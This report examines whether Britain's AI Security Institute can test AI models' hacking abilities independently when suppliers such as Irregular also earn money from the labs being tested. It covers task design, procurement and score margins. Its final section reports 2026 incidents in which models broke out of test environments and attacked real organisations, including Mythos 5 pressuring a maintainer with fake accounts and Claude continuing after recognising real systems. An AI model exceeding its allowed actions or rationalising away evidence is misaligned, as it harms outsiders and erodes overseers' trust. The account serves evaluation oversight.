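# Can public AI testing be independent when the tests are built by firms the AI labs pay?

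## Who tests AI models for governments, and what independence means

Several governments run public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, mainly in hacking, chemistry and biology, and long tasks done without supervision. The models come from a few companies, or labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Britain founded the first of these public bodies in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the US government since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots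 toward safety* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the most capable models and, unlike AISI, operates under a statute.

Ilott and Leung, writing as AISI's director and chief technology officer in *Our First Year*, said that evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". The labs also use the findings when they decide on their own safeguards. AISI never endorses a model as safe, and it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material.

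Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that government should test AI models because it cannot rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own products. The public hopes for independent assurance, which is a conclusion about a product that outsiders can rely on because the tested party could not shape it. But state evaluators get some of their testing material from private firms called tooling suppliers, and at least one of these, Irregular, also earns money from the labs whose models are tested.

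### How a hacking test works

The evaluator starts with a threat, such as a criminal who wants to steal a company's customer records, then builds tasks that require the same skills and a software environment in which the model can attempt them. The simplest kind is the capture-the-flag task, which hackers have long played as a sport. The builder sets up a server with a deliberate weakness and hides a string of characters, the flag, on it. Whoever returns the string solves the task. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) describes how the institute adapted tasks from public competitions and commissioned new ones. The commissioned tasks came first, on the assumption that AISI knew better than a competition organiser which risks it wanted to model.

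The grader is the program or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For a flag, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare two strings, which is much of the format's appeal. A test suite is a fixed set of tasks, along with the environments and graders needed to run and score them. To interpret the scores, the evaluator also wants a human baseline, the measured time or success rate of human experts on the same tasks. Public competitions provide one for free, because hundreds of people may already have tried the tasks. For a commissioned task, someone has to recruit experts and time them.

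Then the evaluator gives the model its tools (a command line, a network scanner) and a budget, which limits the number of steps, the amount of text it may produce or the money a run may cost. A test in which the model takes many steps by itself to reach a goal is called an agentic test. The evaluator may carry out hundreds or thousands of runs. The grader scores them, and analysts or further software go through the logs to see where the model got stuck. Finally the evaluator writes a report, usually in a hurry. Ghanem gave the short window of access before a model's release as one reason AISI moved early to automated tests.

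Each of these steps involves choices that can change the score. In a hypothetical task, a small shop's website has a flaw in its login page. A solver has to find the flaw, use it to get an administrator's password from the database, then log in and open the file that holds the flag.

Suppose a model needs about sixty actions to complete a task. It will fail if the evaluator allows forty and succeed if the evaluator allows a hundred. Or suppose it succeeds in one attempt out of five. An evaluator who reports the average success rate will give 20 per cent. One who allows ten attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will find it solved about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). Both figures are correct, but the second may better indicate what a patient criminal could do.

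The grader matters as much. A model that obtains the password but never opens the file scores zero on a string match. Ghanem called this all-or-nothing scoring a weakness and described splitting a task into checkpoints as a remedy. With one checkpoint for each of the three stages, the same run scores two-thirds. The human baseline changes what a success means. If a competition player needs twenty minutes and an ordinary system administrator needs three hours, the model has done a twenty-minute task or a three-hour task, depending on whom the evaluator recruited. If a past player has posted a solution online, the model may have been trained on it, and this contamination makes the test partly one of memory. Simple mistakes can also distort scores. A database that fails to start gives every model a zero, and a flag in a public folder gives a weak model full marks.

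Apart from the mistakes, most of these settings are defensible, so someone with a stake in the result could change it substantially without falsifying anything. Readers of the final report would not notice unless the evaluator had listed the settings.

Capture-the-flag tasks also leave out much of what real intruders face. Ghanem said the usual task runs only on Linux, in a handful of containers that can all communicate with one another. It has few false trails and hardly any defensive monitoring, so a model has little need to hide its activity. For that reason, AISI has moved towards cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can safely attempt an attack in many stages. AISI's version runs many virtual machines on dedicated servers, with several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network and monitoring tools that may detect the intruder. The designers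 of these ranges also choose what to leave out. In early 2025, AISI's ranges assumed that the attacker already had access to the network, so they did not measure a model's ability to trick an employee into providing it.

Ranges are hard to find because, according to Ghanem, the people who could build good ones are busy defending real systems, and most ranges on the market exist to train humans or to test older kinds of AI. This scarcity partly explains why a public body would turn to specialist firms.

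### Errors in both directions

A test can understate a dangerous ability or overstate it. A tight budget, a missing tool or a broken environment lowers the score, while contamination raises it. A score from a network without defenders also overstates the ability if readers treat it as a forecast of real attacks. If a test understates the ability, officials leave hospitals and power companies unprepared for attacks that the model makes possible. If it overstates the ability, they may hold back a useful product or spend money on the wrong defences, and after a few false alarms ministers will discount the next warning.

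A success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that reaches the flag by the intended route, without having seen the answer, can do that task, but a failure shows only that this set-up did not bring the ability out. AISI tries to learn more from failures by having an expert give the model hints on a hard task, to see how close it was. A test suite also becomes less informative when models are too strong for it. In December 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two OpenAI tools had broken AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. Once models can solve the hardest task, the suite can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one, and the evaluator needs harder tasks quickly.

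A supplier with lab customers could have reasons to bias its results in either direction. It might make their models look harmless, since a low score may suit a lab that wants to release a product. But a lab can also use a high hacking score to advertise a model's capability, and a security firm can expect to sell more tests and more protection when the danger looks large. A firm that sold training environments to labs and test suites to governments could inflate scores unintentionally if the two were similar enough. It would also have a reputation for accuracy to protect with both sets of customers. Knowing that a supplier takes lab money therefore doesn't tell a government which way the results are biased, if at all, so the government cannot simply add a safety margin to correct for it.

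### The parts of independence

People can mean several things when they call a tester independent, and a tester may be independent in some of these senses but not others.

Discussions of independence usually start with funding. British taxpayers fund AISI, so no lab can cut its budget. A firm that depends on lab contracts can lose income if labs stop hiring it, even if the government is its customer for a particular piece of work. Who chooses the evaluator is a separate question from who pays. A company might pay for an inspection but have no say over who carries it out, and a lab that pays a state evaluator nothing can still choose among evaluators by offering its model to one and not another.

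Independence also depends on who built the test. In the shop example, whoever wrote the task and its grader had decided much of what affects the score before the official examiner arrived. Even a state evaluator with public money and its own staff can inherit a supplier's choices, perhaps without knowing that anyone made them.

Whoever has the right to block publication can keep a finding from outsiders. AISI withholds some results it considers sensitive, which is reasonable when a result amounts to instructions for an attack, but outsiders have to trust its judgment about which results are sensitive.

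Staffing complicates AISI's independence because some of its leaders came from AI labs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts recruiting such people as one of AISI's successes, especially since it pays less than the private sector. That pay gap also makes labs attractive future employers, and testers who may later apply to a lab have some reason to stay on good terms with it. Yet a rule against hiring from labs would deprive the institute of much of the expertise that makes its tests useful.

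That leaves control over access to the product, and here AISI is at its weakest.

### Access by permission

AISI has no legal power to make a lab hand over a model. In late 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described AISI as dependent on the labs' goodwill.

In September 2026 that goodwill was not enough. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had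 asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

The fullest account is Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, and that it took the same position on every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The administration had been preparing its own review for some time. In early August, officials met technology executives to finalise a security check on models that their developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

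On 11 October, 17 days after the first report, The Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed course, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the British government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government.

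AISI can test a publicly available model like anyone else, so with the September releases it mainly lost testing time, especially before release, when a finding can still change what the lab does. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so AISI had no access to that model for a while. The pressure came from a foreign government with influence over the labs, and an arrangement between AISI and the companies could do little about that possibility.

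Whether a law would help is disputed. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's framework. The committee's MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access nor action when public and company assessments differ. By then the government had tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products where a firm's model counts as a critical supply to essential services. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected making pre-release testing compulsory, arguing that Britain might lose access to the most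 advanced models. Constantin reported that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator is created. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The disagreement is over whether labs would give up British customers rather than submit to a test. There is little evidence on this. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that labs delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. The EU has an AI statute and Britain does not, so the difference suggests that regulation delays or blocks some releases, but far from all of them. The figures cannot isolate the effect of mandatory testing.

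An examiner who needs a company's permission also has a motive to go easy on that company. But in October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which traces part of a serious incident to failures in Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, whose cooperation AISI needs.

### Independence and competence

The incident, however, happened in the AI Security Institute's (AISI) own hacking tests. In July 2026, models under evaluation took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported no real-world harm and has since worked on its containment and monitoring. Public funding did not prevent AISI's error, which was to run a dangerous test in an environment from which the model could reach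 outsiders.

A tester that depends on AI labs for most of its income can still measure a model's abilities correctly. It may employ better hackers than a government can afford and build more realistic cyber ranges. But even a correct finding would give weak assurance, because a reader outside the firm could not tell whether the customer had influenced it.

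## The firms that built Britain's AI cyber tests

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes a short notice when it awards a contract. Between September 2023 and July 2025, DSIT awarded at least ten contracts for tests of AI models' hacking abilities or for closely related research. The contracts went to six suppliers and were worth about £9.3 million in total.

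| Supplier | Period | Value | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | From September 2023 | £406,100 | Evaluations of hacking ability |
| Gray Swan | January to March 2024 | £128,770 | Measuring hacking ability; research on safeguards |
| Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | February to April 2024 | £293,151 | Hacking evaluations, safeguards analysis, advice |
| Gray Swan | June to October 2024 | £440,000 | Private capture-the-flag tasks; tests of safeguards |
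| Pattern Labs | September 2024 to June 2025 | £459,000 | A suite of misuse evaluations, with advice |
| Pattern Labs | September 2024 to June 2025 | £459,875 | Attacks on AI models and defences against them |
| Rethink Priorities | December 2024 to September 2025 | £545,000 | Capture-the-flag tasks |
| Hack The Box | January to June 2025 | £590,500 | Cyber ranges modelled on critical national infrastructure |
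| "SpecOpsInc" | March to April 2025 | £999,600 | Cyber ranges modelled on company networks |
| Rethink Priorities UK | From July 2025 | £5,000,000 | Research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy |

DSIT awarded the earliest contracts without competition. It explained in *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) that, for technical reasons, only Trail of Bits, a security firm, could supply the evaluations it wanted. The buyer for that contract was the Foundation Model Taskforce, the government team that later became AISI. In *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), DSIT gave the same explanation for its first purchase from Pattern Labs. Two months later it raised that contract's value by half, from £195,434 to £293,151, and changed its end date (DSIT, 2024). Gray Swan, an AI security firm in Pittsburgh, also got its first contract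 without competition (DSIT, 2024).

From the summer of 2024, DSIT bought through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of approved suppliers. The department can hold a small competition among firms on the list or buy directly from one of them. Its notices put both under the same heading, so outsiders can't tell whether Pattern Labs had to compete for the two contracts it received that September.

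DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) reports 18 bids for the largest contract, 13 of them from small and medium-sized organisations. DSIT chose Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research organisation. The contract's final value was twice the initial estimate of £2.5 million. The department gave quality a weight of 70 per cent, price 20 and social value 10. Independence from the labs was not a separate criterion, although the assessors may have considered it under quality. The number of bids suggests that the government had more choice in 2025 than in 2023, at least for general research and evaluation work.

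### What the suppliers had to deliver

The £459,000 contract with Pattern Labs required much more than writing test questions. DSIT (2024) wanted a plan for "a comprehensive suite of evaluations of frontier models", covering abilities that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Pattern Labs had to design the evaluations, defend their robustness, and supply a "justification of why this suite of evaluations is comprehensive". It also had to advise on how to use the tests and give feedback on "other evaluations and products DSIT produces".

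So one firm proposed what to test, argued that nothing important was missing, and commented on the rest of the department's work. A buyer with little expertise often has to buy advice and product together, and in 2024 few people had built such tests. But the arrangement works only if someone at AISI can challenge the firm's claim that nothing important is missing, because an ability left out of the tests won't appear in the logs, where a broken grader tends to show up eventually.

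In the other September contract, on safeguards, DSIT (2024) commissioned new attacks that get a model to do things it should refuse, defences against those attacks, and datasets of requests a model should refuse. Pattern Labs' research team met an AISI researcher weekly. PublicTechnology, which quoted more of the contract, listed Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and the system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT among the targets. It also quoted the supplier's website from that time: "We enable labs to push the frontier of technology". DSIT could therefore have known in 2024 that the firm regarded labs as its market.

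Two other suppliers built capture-the-flag tasks. DSIT asked Gray Swan for scenarios that would be kept private, each testing a specific skill, plus a longer exercise that simulated an entire attack (DSIT, 2024). It asked Rethink Priorities for tasks that would isolate the individual abilities a model needs for an attack (DSIT, 2025).

DSIT described its requirements for the cyber ranges more precisely. The notices for Hack The Box, which runs an online platform for practising hacking, and for a Seattle company that DSIT (2025) called "SpecOpsInc" contain nearly the same list. That company is probably SpecterOps, a security firm that AISI has publicly thanked for building its ranges. As DSIT (2025) set out for Hack The Box, the supplier had to deliver:

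- a specification for a complex environment that works with Inspect, AISI's own testing software
- specifications for the tasks inside it
- a solver for each task, to prove that the task is possible
- an automated grader that gives details of the model's success
- human baselines and an estimate of the expertise needed.

The supplier also had to keep task details away from "any model with logging". A firm that builds a hacking task will want to try it on a good model, but if the model's operator records the session, the task and perhaps its solution end up on a lab's servers and could enter later training data. DSIT's short description of the Pattern Labs contract has no such rule, though the full contract may have one. Under DSIT's *Order Form* (2024), Hack The Box sent an invoice after a preparatory phase and then after each scenario, and DSIT approved payment only when a scenario was successfully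 complete.

These terms protect against leaks and unfinished work, but the same firm still writes the task, its official solution, the grader and the baseline. Its baseline deserves some caution even if the firm has no AI labs as customers, because a firm that has just charged for a difficult range has little reason to find that people solve it quickly.

### The tests in use in April 2026

By spring 2026 AISI had 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four difficulty levels, which it calls technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It built the advanced tasks with Irregular and another security firm, Crystal Peak Security, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. These may require a model to work out what a program does without its source code, exploit errors in how software handles memory, attack encryption, or unpack disguised malware.

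That April, AISI reported on two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table compares their average success rates at the expert level with those of two other models. The error margins come from the blog monkfrom.earth.

| Model | Lab | Expert tasks solved | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% | ±8.0 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% | ±8.7 |
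| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% | ±9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% | ±10.0 |

The margins are too wide to rank the top two models. They barely separate GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4, since GPT-5.5's lowest plausible score (63.4) is slightly above GPT-5.4's highest (62.2). The 73 per cent that AISI reported for Mythos Preview in its earlier post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is also within the margin.

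The margins are wide partly because there are few expert tasks. AISI's post on Mythos Preview reports five attempts per task. All four percentages in the table are consistent with 105 attempts, or 21 tasks, with 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes. If this reconstruction is right, each task accounts for 4.8 percentage points. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are 2.8 points apart, so a single task that one lab's model had seen in training could change their order. With so few tasks, a supplier could affect a published comparison without meaning to.

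To test models on longer attacks, AISI uses a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without any passwords. It has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and copy data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones for scoring. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

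Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, and that no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps across its ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's first report, averaged 16. The network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so AISI limited its conclusion to small and weakly defended systems.

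In its post on Mythos Preview, AISI wrote that "we built" the range, without naming a supplier. The news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* describes the range as a simulation built with SpecterOps. Both can be true, since AISI hosts the ranges and sets their requirements, but someone who read only AISI's post would not learn that an outside firm was involved.

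A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither model solved it in April, and both got stuck in the ordinary office systems before they reached the industrial part. AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. Hack The Box may have built Cooling Tower, because its contract was for industrial scenarios of this kind. SpecterOps may also have built it, because AISI thanked the firm for "ranges" in the plural.

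The same post contains AISI's best-known trend, the growth in models' estimated time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in experts' working time, that it completes 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 AISI calculated that time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At the upper end, the estimates depend on only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Under a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time and Mythos Preview solved all six. AISI acknowledged that its suite had nearly reached the limit of what it could measure.

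### Irregular's other customers

Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, was called Pattern Labs until September 2025. It announced the new name in *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, which listed work connected with three labs. OpenAI cites Irregular's evaluations in the system cards (the technical reports that accompany a release) for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Irregular wrote a paper with Anthropic on protecting models and user data during use. Google DeepMind's researchers used Irregular's platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks. The announcement also named the British government as a partner in "vetting cyber capabilities in frontier models".

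The Israeli business newspaper CTech reported that Irregular had contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is stronger evidence of payment than a citation or a joint paper. The company's press release, Irregular (2025), described both labs as partners whose models it evaluates. The relationship with Anthropic continued into 2026. Chaos Labs' *Capture the Flag* recounts how Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems that year during tests run with Irregular.

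Pattern Labs, a small firm, was designing hacking tests for Anthropic in the same months as it was designing them for the British government, which tests Anthropic's models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, halfway through the firm's two larger AISI contracts. Pattern Labs wrote that its own suite of cyber evaluations was used to assess the model, and that it had handled the design, implementation and analysis. It found the model "responsibly secure". Anthropic's system card described the challenges as developed jointly with expert partners.

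Irregular reported "millions in annual revenue" in September 2025 but did not say how much came from labs. Its three contracts with AISI total about £1.2 million over roughly 17 months. If "millions" meant only a few million dollars, the British government was a substantial customer, and Irregular had a commercial reason to satisfy both the government and the labs.

Investors add to the dependence on labs. Irregular raised $80 million in two rounds, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint. In *Partnering with Irregular*, Sequoia said it was attracted to the company because "embedding directly" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lets Irregular see advanced models before their release and has made it indispensable to the labs. A firm valued for its access can lose far more than the fees from one contract if a lab shuts it out.

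The access also helps AISI, because a test builder who has seen unreleased models at work can better judge which tasks will still be difficult in six months. Firms gain this knowledge through their connections to the labs, so AISI would find it hard to hire an unconnected firm that had it.

### A common scale of difficulty

Irregular also supplies SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities and Exploits), a method for scoring how hard a hacking task is. It is meant to let an evaluator say, for example, that a model reliably solves level 3 tasks but fails at level 7. According to Irregular's press release and Sequoia, the British government and Anthropic both use SOLVE, including for Anthropic's assessment of cyber risks in Claude 4.

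To score a task, someone who knows the solution answers questions about how hard it is to read the code, find the weakness and write a working attack, and how much specialist knowledge the solver needs. Each of these four parts gets a score from 0 to 10, and a formula combines them into a total close to the score of the hardest part. A newcomer could solve a task with a total below 4, while a task with a total of 9 or more requires top-level skill.

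Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes the result as a structured judgement, not an objective score. To check it, the company used 16 challenges from a 2023 Australian competition that more than 2,000 teams had entered. SOLVE scores accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72 per cent of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it (both on logarithmic scales). The fit is good, but the sample is small and Irregular assigned the scores itself. The company acknowledges that experts may disagree about a score, that some scores look wrong, and that a task that is difficult for people may not be difficult for a model.

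The formula gives one judgement a lot of weight. For SOLVE+, an extension to attacks with many steps, Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* prints it in full. If a step demands several abilities with ratings c₁ to cₙ, its score is

ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1)).

Subtracting n − 1 cancels the abilities rated zero. A step that an author rates 5 for writing the attack, 3 for avoiding detection and zero for everything else scores 5.1, which Irregular calls medium. If the author had rated the attack 7, the step would score 7.0, which is hard. The rating for avoiding detection hardly changes the score in either case. Irregular tries to limit such differences in rating with a table of described examples for each rating, and requires a colleague to review the scores before it launches a scenario.

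A shared scale makes results easier to compare, but it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence that they are right. If SOLVE rates a type of task as harder than it is, AISI and Anthropic will both overestimate a model that solves it. It is uncertain how far this applies to AISI, because its posts on the 2026 results use the four levels and experts' working time, and do not mention SOLVE.

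### The other suppliers and the labs

SpecterOps also sells to both governments and AI companies. Its datasheet, *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026), advertises ranges to agencies that want to know whether a model threatens national security and to companies that want to know whether they can safely release one. The firm describes itself as neutral and "trusted by AI developers and government evaluators", which implies that it has lab customers, though it names none. It has dozens of ready-made scenarios and builds others to order.

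The datasheet also includes a message of thanks from AISI. A government testimonial helps SpecterOps sell ranges, so the firm has a reason to keep AISI's good opinion. That incentive works against any pressure to please labs that pay it.

The procurement notices do not show whether Trail of Bits, Gray Swan, Hack The Box, Rethink Priorities or Crystal Peak Security also work for AI labs, because DSIT's notices have no entry for a supplier's other customers. Irregular does work for labs, but that is no evidence about the other firms. Crystal Peak does not appear in any of the ten notices, so it is not clear who paid it or how much.

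### What AISI does itself

AISI chooses the models, sets the number of attempts and the budgets (a subject it has also studied with Irregular), runs the tests and writes up the results. A supplier that delivered its tasks in 2025 would not have known which models AISI would test with them in 2026, so it would have found it hard to favour one.

The software is also AISI's own. Inspect is a platform for running evaluations, and Inspect Cyber is an extension for hacking tests that automates connecting a model to its tools and setting up the environment. Both are open source. A developer describes a test in two files, one for the task and one for the infrastructure, and can then produce variants with different instructions or tools. According to AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, the institute used the extension internally for months before releasing it, both for simple capture-the-flag tasks and for ranges.

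Suppliers must deliver ranges that work with Inspect, so AISI can run the ranges itself, repeat a doubtful result and change suppliers without rebuilding everything. Inspect's code is public, so a lab or an academic can look for faults in it, but the tasks stay private.

AISI controls some of the baselines. It says it timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks it uses for time horizons and relied on expert estimates for the others. The six longest tasks have only a few timed baselines. For the ranges, DSIT's contracts made the supplier responsible for baselines.

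Besides adapting public capture-the-flag tasks, AISI's staff do some testing that relies little on suppliers. Ghanem described open-ended sessions in which an expert plays a criminal of modest skill, asks a new model how to reach some goal, and presses for detail wherever the answers become worrying. AISI's experts also judged model-written malware by hand, because in early 2025 this was still the fastest way to get a result. This work produces expert impressions rather than percentage scores, but it could alert AISI if a purchased test suite made a model look much weaker than it is.

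### What remains undisclosed

AISI has not published how many of the 95 tasks, or of the expert tasks, came from Irregular, Crystal Peak or anyone else. The contract values are a poor guide to how many tasks each firm supplied. Pattern Labs received more than a quarter of the £4.3 million that DSIT committed before the £5 million contract, but more than a third of its share paid for the separate work on safeguards. It is also unclear how many tasks from the earlier contracts were still in use in 2026.

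It is also unknown whether labs have bought the same tasks or similar ones. Irregular sells access to a private set of attack scenarios, and it says some frontier models have already been tested on them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them. This is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing the scenarios with AISI's tasks. Even if no tasks are shared, a model tuned by its lab on one set of Irregular's tasks would probably do better on another, partly because it would be familiar with how Irregular designs them.

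The contracts would show what DSIT allows, but it publishes them with parts blacked out. One of the fuller texts, Gray Swan's first contract, *Robust Safeguards and Offensive Cyber Capability Measurement*, uses the government's standard short form. The form defines a conflict of interest as a clash between the supplier's "financial or personal duties" and its duties to the buyer, "in the reasonable opinion of the Buyer". The department therefore decides whether having an AI lab as a customer counts as a conflict. The form also distinguishes rights in material made under the contract from rights in what the supplier already had, so a firm that adapted one of its older tasks for AISI could presumably keep selling the original.

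Hack The Box's order form lists the standard schedules that apply to the contract, and none is about conflicts of interest. The general government terms underlying the contract may cover conflicts, as may three special terms that DSIT has redacted. The notices for Pattern Labs, the supplier with the best-documented lab income, do not give its conflict terms.

The notices can also come late. DSIT awarded the Rethink Priorities contract for capture-the-flag tasks in December 2024 and published the notice on 2 October 2025, two days after the contract ended. The "SpecOpsInc" notice appeared eight weeks after its contract ended. Anyone relying on these notices could have objected to a supplier's other customers only after the contract was over.

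AISI's reports, the notices and the coverage of the April results contain no evidence that a supplier skewed a score. Two comparisons also make a large distortion unlikely. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored highest on both the capture-the-flag tasks and the range that SpecterOps helped to build, and a bias specific to Irregular's tasks would not explain the range result. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to AISI's 4.7. These comparisons are too rough to detect a distortion of five points. To do that, AISI would have to compare each model's results on Irregular's tasks with its results on other builders' tasks of similar difficulty, but the published averages combine the two.

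## The 2026 failures in a shared test environment

Irregular ran hacking tests for several labs in environments that should have had no internet connection. In July 2026, it emerged that some of these environments were connected. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used the connection to break into the systems of real organisations. Comparing scores would not have caught this fault.

### How the cases became public

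On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This separate accident led to the discovery of the failures by prompting Anthropic to search its own records, as Anthropic explained on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

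Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, all involving Irregular's environment. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published.

Each incident happened during a capture-the-flag task. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. In the first incident, Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it worked out that the system was real and carried on.

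In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then got further into that company's systems. Mythos 5 had considered that it might be on the real internet, but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. In the third incident, an unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

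OpenAI's disclosure followed on 4 August. Irregular had told the company on 29 July that a model had exploited a real website, again because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target, and had used credentials it found to operate the site (OpenAI, 2026). CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* gives 29 July as the date of the incident, but OpenAI does not say when the run took place. On 5 August Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal environment.

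Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident to the company's first count. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR's planned review of the incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Irregular's environments had therefore given models internet access, at least at times, for about six months before anyone noticed.

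Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developer intends. By 31 August, it also had AISI's incident to consider. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems, alongside the security failure.

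### What Irregular said

Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The firm said there had been no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack, and that no issues remained open. It also said it was preparing a white paper on running such tests safely.

The Record then asked Irregular whether any other clients had been affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The spokesperson said an investigation was under way and gave no details. Irregular would not say whether the "issues" it had closed were misconfigurations or undisclosed incidents, and it did not answer when asked whether it was looking for further cases. The Record also found the firm's description of the attacks hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 had gone to "extensive lengths". Both descriptions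 could be accurate, because the models used basic techniques but were very persistent.

The clients also described the fault differently. Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said both could have checked the connections beforehand and watched the logs during the tests. None of these statements makes clear whether someone chose a wrong setting or each side assumed the other would block internet access.

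### One supplier, several labs

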